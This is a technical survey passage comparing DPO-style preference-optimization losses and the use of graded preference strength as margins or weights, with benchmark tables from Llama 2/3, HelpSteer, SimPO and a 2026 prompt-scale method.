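Every loss pushes the close pair harder than the clear pair. γ-PO reduces the ratio of the close pair's push to the clear pair's, mostly because any positive target does so, while AMaPO more than doubles it. MADPO barely changes the push at this setting.

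Since no offset can raise a push above 1, AMaPO adds little to the push on badly misranked pairs and most to pairs that the model ranks correctly by less than the average amount. γ-PO also changes the push on badly misranked pairs very little. Lowering its target from 1 to 0.5 reduces the push on a pair with a margin of −3 only from 0.98 to 0.97, so it gives almost no protection from a wrong label when the model strongly favors the other response. This may be why γ-PO's advantage didn't grow when labels were flipped.

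### Whose gap is it?

Sun and colleagues treat a large margin as a sign that the label is reliable, while Deng and colleagues treat a large score gap as a sign that the model has learned the pair. Both can be right, but neither the margin nor the score gap measures how strongly people prefer the chosen response.

| Method | What it adapts to | Effect on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Human or automatic ratings | Larger offset |
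| γ-PO | The model's own margin | Larger target |
| AlphaDPO | The model's own log ratios | Larger offset |
| β-DPO | The model's average margin in a batch | Smaller change in probabilities |
| MADPO | A reward model's gap | Slightly smaller weight |
| AMaPO | The model's own score gap | No offset |

Of these sources, only human ratings record preference strength directly. MADPO's reward model learns from choices that don't record strength, so the gap between its rewards reflects at best how much annotators agree. The margin of the model being trained is an even less direct measure. Every margin is zero when DPO training starts, so a version of γ-PO built on DPO gives every pair the same target, whether the responses differ in a dose or a comma. Later, if the model has learned the preference about the comma but not the one about the dose, γ-PO sets a larger target margin for the comma pair.

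### Training only on the smallest gaps

Developers can also act on the gap by choosing which pairs to train on. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, computed implicit reward margins with a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins and used them to train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

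| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about one point on all four datasets. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so some of the benefit there came from training less.

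The method selects the tenth of pairs with the lowest margins, so it takes the most negative margins first rather than those closest to zero. The argument for it, that DPO's push is largest near a margin of zero, ignores negative margins. If the selecting model misranks more than a tenth of the pairs, as implicit rewards usually do, every selected pair is misranked. The results are therefore better evidence for training on a model's mistakes than for training on close pairs.

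Some of those mistakes will be errors in the labels. In a test with reward models on SHP, keeping 5% of the pairs gave 62.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for 10%, 71.1% for 15% and 70.1% for the full dataset. The pairs with the very lowest margins may include too many bad labels. Too little data is unlikely to explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a tenth of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, was enough for 73.3%.

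### A different loss for close pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels by the difference between the two responses' ratings, which a language model had assigned, and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each level. Models trained on pairs with larger rating differences performed better.

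Their method, MixDPO, still uses the close pairs. It runs DPO on the clear pairs, from the largest rating difference to the smallest, and then does supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the close pairs. Fine-tuning doesn't push down the probability of the rejected responses, so it avoids likelihood displacement. This method is unrelated to the MixDPO that Imai and colleagues based on the mixed logit model.

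With Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. With Mistral 7B it was 7.7%, compared with 5.1%. But Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method is also sensitive to the definition of a close pair. The default threshold, a rating difference of 0.5, sent 7,387 pairs to fine-tuning. Raising it to 1 cut the win rate on AlpacaEval to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut it to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

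In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next closest 10%, so that DPO trained on the closest ones. The win rate dropped to 8.7%. The gain therefore depended on which pairs got which loss, not just on the extra round of fine-tuning.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different gaps. A small rating difference means that a judge found the responses about equally good, while a small or negative implicit margin means that a model hasn't learned the preference. Two sets of medicine instructions with different doses can have a large rating difference and a small implicit margin, which makes the pair a good candidate for a strong push. A pair with a small rating difference and a large implicit margin needs no more training.

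### Label noise and the stage of training

How much to trust the label on a close or misranked pair depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose a model's margins correctly give the log-odds of people's preferences, and some labels have been flipped at random. The table then gives the chance that a label is correct.

| Margin on the labelled pair | 2% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
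| 3 | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| −3 | 70.9% | 16.6% |

If 2% of labels are flipped at random, a label that the model strongly contradicts is still probably correct, which supports pushing hard on misranked pairs, but if 20% are flipped, that label is probably wrong. Labels on close pairs remain mostly correct at either rate, so random flips are a reason to reduce the push on those pairs somewhat, but not to discard them. Real errors are probably more common on close pairs than random flips would suggest, which is another reason to reduce the push.

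The mix of correct and wrong labels among misranked pairs also changes during training. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a model learns the correct ones first. When it has learned 80% of the correct labels, 1,800 correct and 1,000 wrong ones remain, so 64% of the unlearned labels are correct. When it has learned 95%, only 450 correct labels remain, or 31% of the unlearned ones. Concentrating on misranked pairs would therefore help at 80% but do harm by 95%. If only 200 labels were wrong, 71% of the unlearned labels would still be correct at 95%.

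Setting higher targets for clear pairs makes most sense when labels are noisy and training is short. Sun and colleagues trained for one epoch. In a longer run, the higher targets would keep pushing pairs the model has already learned, causing the overfitting that the other approach tries to avoid.

Human strength labels could help a developer decide how to treat a misranked pair. In the repeated judgments described earlier, people stood by a "much better" preference more often than a "slightly better" one, so a "much better" label that the model contradicts is more likely to reflect a real preference the model hasn't learned. The model's own margin can't provide this information, because it is equally negative whether the model has missed a preference or the annotator has made a mistake.

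## Do strength-based margins produce better models?

Meta used graded labels to set margins in the explicit reward models behind its Llama 2 chat models before DPO had that option. *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting over a million comparisons, in which annotators also picked one of four grades for the strength of their preference. The loss subtracted a grade-dependent amount from the gap between the two responses' scores. ODPO later did the same with the implicit reward margin, where the gap is between two log ratios.

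### Llama 2 added a margin and Llama 3 removed it

Meta tried two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model. The table shows the share of held-out pairs that each version ranked correctly. The margins in brackets are listed from the strongest preference grade to the weakest.

| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
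| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the least clear. Overall, either set of margins raised accuracy by about half a point. Meta argues that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for the chat model. But clear pairs became rarer as the project went on, because the chat models improved and annotators more often found two responses about equally good.

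The margins also pushed the reward model towards extreme scores, splitting responses into a high group and a low group, and large margins widened the split. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of scores. Meta rescaled the scores to a standard spread before reinforcement learning, so a uniform increase in every gap would not have affected the chat model. But rescaling doesn't undo a split into two groups, and the reward gives a model little guidance when most of its responses are already in the high group. The test covered only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the margins improved the chat model's responses.

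A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to diminishing improvements as the amount of data grew, but gives no figures. One plausible explanation is that a reward model trained on more comparisons can draw on more pairs that resemble each other, so the strength grade adds less information.

Annotators for Llama 3 still graded their preferences on four levels, but Meta used the grades as a filter, training both the reward model and DPO only on pairs with one of the top two grades. Filtering is a coarse form of weighting, with a weight of 1 for some pairs and 0 for the rest. It also leaves less variation in preference strength for a margin to reflect, because the remaining pairs would have had margins of 1 and 2/3 under Llama 2's small margins.

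Other early results on reward models were more favourable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) set the margin using a calculated preference strength. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly, because the gaps there were already large, but it worked well combined with soft labels. Adding a margin to all the data also helped. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusted the margin by the reward model's confidence, to avoid the cost of human grades, and reports gains in reward accuracy and downstream tasks.

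### A weight did better than a margin

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs and the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The first was the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the second subtracted the grade (1, 2 or 3) from the score gap, and the third multiplied the loss by the grade. They trained with each loss twice, starting once from the ordinary language model and once from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The scores are percentages on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

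| Loss | From the language model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Grade as margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Grade as weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before any of this training, so only the weighted loss improved on it.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing loss values. Suppose annotators marked a response as much better, and the reward model scores it 1 point above the other response. The ranking is correct, but the margin loss is 2.13, while the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss on a correct prediction could pull the model away from that prediction. Both losses push the pair's reward gap upward, however, so any harm has to come through other pairs, whose updates to the same parameters can conflict with this one.

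The pushes give a clearer picture of how the losses divide up the training:

| Predicted gap | Grade | Plain | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Slightly better | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | Much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, the margin loss treats serious and trivial mistakes almost the same, while the weighted loss counts a serious mistake three times as much as a trivial one. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap, the margin loss, rather than the weighted loss, keeps training the model to widen the gap.

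The Chat-Hard part of RewardBench, which pairs a good response with a great one, fits this account. There, the models trained from the ordinary language model scored 80.3 with the plain loss, 78.5 with the margin and 83.5 with the weight. Llama 2's large margins also slightly reduced accuracy on similar responses. But when training started from the helpfulness model, the margin did slightly better than the plain loss on Chat-Hard, 83.8 against 82.9, so the harm isn't consistent.

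These differences are small. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, and the team chose learning rates and checkpoints by RewardBench score, which favours lucky runs. Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the team kept the pairs where annotators' grades varied widely, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

### The same losses in DPO

Wang and colleagues also put the three losses into DPO, with the same 70-billion-parameter model and the same labels.

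| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Grade as margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Grade as weight | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

They conclude that the weighted version did best and that this shows modelling preference strength is important. The table gives little support for that. The standard errors on AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points and the Arena-Hard intervals extend almost 3 points either way, so the three versions are indistinguishable.

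This was also a weak test of margins. The best beta in the search for the margin version was 0.001. At that value, a log-ratio gap of 100 gives an implicit reward margin of only 0.1, so no pair could come near the targets of 1 and 3. The pushes therefore stayed close to their starting values, 0.73 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better", and the offset worked as a mild weight.

The source of the chosen and rejected labels made far more difference. When the team reran plain DPO on pairs derived from separate helpfulness ratings of the two responses instead of direct comparisons, the AlpacaEval score dropped from 40.4% to 32.6%.

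### A margin without strength labels

SimPO, which appeared in 2024, has a margin but ignores preference strength. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is the same for every pair. There is no reference model, so the quantity inside the brackets compares the model's own probabilities and not how far training has moved them. With beta at 2.5 and $\gamma$ at 1.375, the chosen response clears the target when its tokens are on average about 73% more likely than those of the rejected one.

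In the ablations in *SimPO* (2024), removing either length normalization or the margin $\gamma$ made the model worse. Removing length normalization hurt more. Without it, the model learned poorly from pairs in which the better response was shorter, and its reward rose strongly with length. A margin can therefore help without carrying any information about preference strength, which makes SimPO a useful comparison for methods with graded margins.

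### Dividing by a learned prompt scale

Khorasani and colleagues compared these methods under matched conditions in September 2026, along with a new one of their own. It combines graded margins with a number $q$ for each prompt, meant to allow for noisier preferences on some prompts than on others. They tried two places for the margin. If $m$ is the implicit reward margin and $k$ the grade (1, 2 or 3), the score inside the logistic function is either

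$$\frac{m}{q} - k \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m-k}{q}.$$

The left-hand version, "advantage-only", measures strength in units of noise, so a noisier prompt needs a wider margin. When $q$ is 2, a "much better" pair must reach a margin of 6. The right-hand version, "whole-residual", measures strength in units of reward. The required margin for that pair stays at 3 whatever the value of $q$, and a larger $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to a shortfall.

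Because most prompts have only one pair, Khorasani and colleagues learned $q$ from all the prompts together. They split the prompts into five groups and trained five pilot models with graded margins, each on four of the groups. For each prompt, they took the margins of its pairs from the pilot that had not trained on it. They then trained a small network to predict $q$ from the prompt, with $q$ limited to between 0.5 and 2. Finally, they froze this network and used it to train the final model, which does not need the network after training.

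The fitted $q$ isn't a clean measure of noise, and it isn't presented as one. If a pilot's margin falls short of the grade, a larger $q$ reduces the loss, whether the cause is disagreement among annotators, a hard prompt or a poor pilot. As a result, a pair with a higher grade can get a weaker push. Suppose the pilots reach a margin of 0.5 on two prompts, one with a "much better" pair and one with a "slightly better" pair. The shortfalls are 2.5 and 0.5, so the "much better" prompt is more likely to get a large $q$. In the whole-residual version, a $q$ of 2 would cut the push on its pair from 0.92 to 0.39, below the 0.62 that the "slightly better" pair gets at a $q$ of 1.

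The full method uses the whole-residual version with length normalization.

### Results against DPO

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3, with 150 updates for each final model. A separate Skywork reward model judged responses to 800 held-out prompts. The table gives win rates against plain DPO, with ties counting as half a win.

| Method | Uses grades | Length normalization | Win rate | 95% interval |
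|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPO | Yes | No | 45.8% | 42.4–49.2% |
| ODPO | Yes | No | 52.8% | 49.4–56.2% |
| Graded margins | Yes | No | 54.8% | 51.4–58.2% |
| Graded margins, prompt scale (whole-residual) | Yes | No | 55.8% | 52.4–59.2% |
| Full method without the prompt scale | Yes | Yes | 56.6% | 53.1–60.0% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | 58.9% | 55.6–62.4% |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 65.3% | 62.0–68.6% |

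Graded margins alone help little here. They beat DPO by a few points, but the average difference in reward was +0.32, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.82, which includes zero. The entries for ODPO and graded margins are also less independent than they look, because in this experiment they are two settings of one loss. Both subtract a multiple of the grade from the margin, 0.75 for ODPO and 1 for graded margins. Amini and colleagues mostly used a logarithm of the score difference instead.

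Even the small gain may not come from the grades. In the DPO-PoP experiments, a model trained with a uniform offset of 1 won 54.9% of comparisons with plain DPO. Khorasani and colleagues didn't test a uniform offset within DPO, so their results can't separate the effect of the grades from the effect of having an offset at all.

MMPO's poor results are also hard to interpret. The chosen slope, the largest of the four tried, turned the three grades into soft labels of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to target margins of 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6. At a margin of zero, the gradients for the three grades have sizes of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.50. This is close to plain DPO, with slightly less training on weak preferences.

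Most of the full method's lead comes from combining length normalization with the prompt scale. Graded margins without either give 54.8%. Adding the prompt scale raises this to 55.8%, adding length normalization instead raises it to 56.6%, and adding both raises it to 65.3%. The full method beat the version without the prompt scale in 57.7% of direct comparisons, with an interval from 54.3% to 61.0%. The 55.8% run is not fully comparable with the full method, because its prompt scale came from one-billion-parameter pilots rather than eight-billion-parameter ones.

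The full method was not tested without grades. Every version of it subtracts $k$, so we can't tell from its 65.3% whether the grades contributed anything. The closest comparison is with SimPO, which uses one margin for all pairs and did at least as well as length-normalized graded margins without the prompt scale. Those two methods also differ in other ways, such as the reference model.

### Other models, datasets and judges

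With a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 800 prompts, graded margins won 50.6% of comparisons with DPO, and SimPO won 51.2%, so neither clearly beat it. The full method still won 61.5%. On HelpSteer2, with 224 test prompts, graded margins won 52.2%. SimPO won 63.0% and the full method 64.7%, which is too close to tell them apart.

The order changed with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the eight-billion-parameter models' responses on AlpacaEval with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rates were 16.4% for DPO, 15.7% for graded margins, 15.3% for SimPO, 17.8% for the full method without the prompt scale and 21.6% for the full method. SimPO no longer led DPO. Graded margins scored 0.7 points below DPO, after scoring 0.7 points above it in the 70-billion-parameter test by Wang and colleagues. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

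The full method's advantage is consistent across these tests, and it isn't an artefact of a damaged baseline, since DPO itself beat the untrained starting model 59.4% of the time. Still, the evidence has several weaknesses:

- The main results come from a single random seed, and the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts. The team did repeat three earlier versions of the method with a second seed, at one billion parameters, and the win rates moved by less than a point.
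- A reward model did most of the judging. It may share preferences with the training data that human readers wouldn't.
- Khorasani and colleagues didn't retune every competing method fully. β-DPO won 57.6% of comparisons on HelpSteer2 but only 8.7% in the main experiment, where its responses were more than twice as long as DPO's. A setting that fails this badly says little about the method.
- The five pilots took 1,133 updates between them. With the final model's 150, that is more than eight times the training that DPO received. Developers can reuse the pilots for other variants, but nobody has yet shown what DPO or SimPO would do with the same total.

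Hyperparameters can affect results as much as the choice of loss. On HelpSteer2, when the team varied only the learning rate and training length for the whole-residual version without length normalization, its win rate ranged from 50.0% to 60.3%. Changing the multiplier on the grades from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 lowered the win rate from 60.3% to about 54%, although with 224 prompts the intervals overlap. The team did not try a multiplier of zero.

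### What developers do with graded labels

Lambert notes that using the strength of preferences, instead of reducing grades to a plain choice, has improved some models but has not become standard. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), on a small open model, describes a typical recipe of two passes of DPO over two public datasets, with a beta of 0.1.

Developers who use grades often use them to weight the reward model's loss. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the weighted loss that had worked best on HelpSteer2. For the INF-ORM reward model, developers had GPT-4o grade each pair and gave the three grades values of 1, 3 and 10. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same values and calls them margins, but its formula multiplies the loss by them, so a pair marked "much better" counts ten times as much as one marked "slightly better".

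All of these schemes need someone to choose the margins or weights. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats the grades as ordered categories, with thresholds between them on the reward scale. Its reward models ranked responses as well as or better than models with hand-picked margins or weights, and their errors were on average 87% less severe than those of a standard Bradley–Terry model. Fitting thresholds to an already trained Bradley–Terry model did not produce the same benefit. These results support using grades in a reward model more strongly than using them in DPO.

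A reward model can also supply the strength of preference in place of human grades. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes training a family of open models with an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model compares them. The paper reports that adjusting the reward model's temperature to calibrate its win and loss probabilities helped to stabilize training. Calibration would make no difference to a loss that used only the winner, so the probabilities probably served as soft labels.
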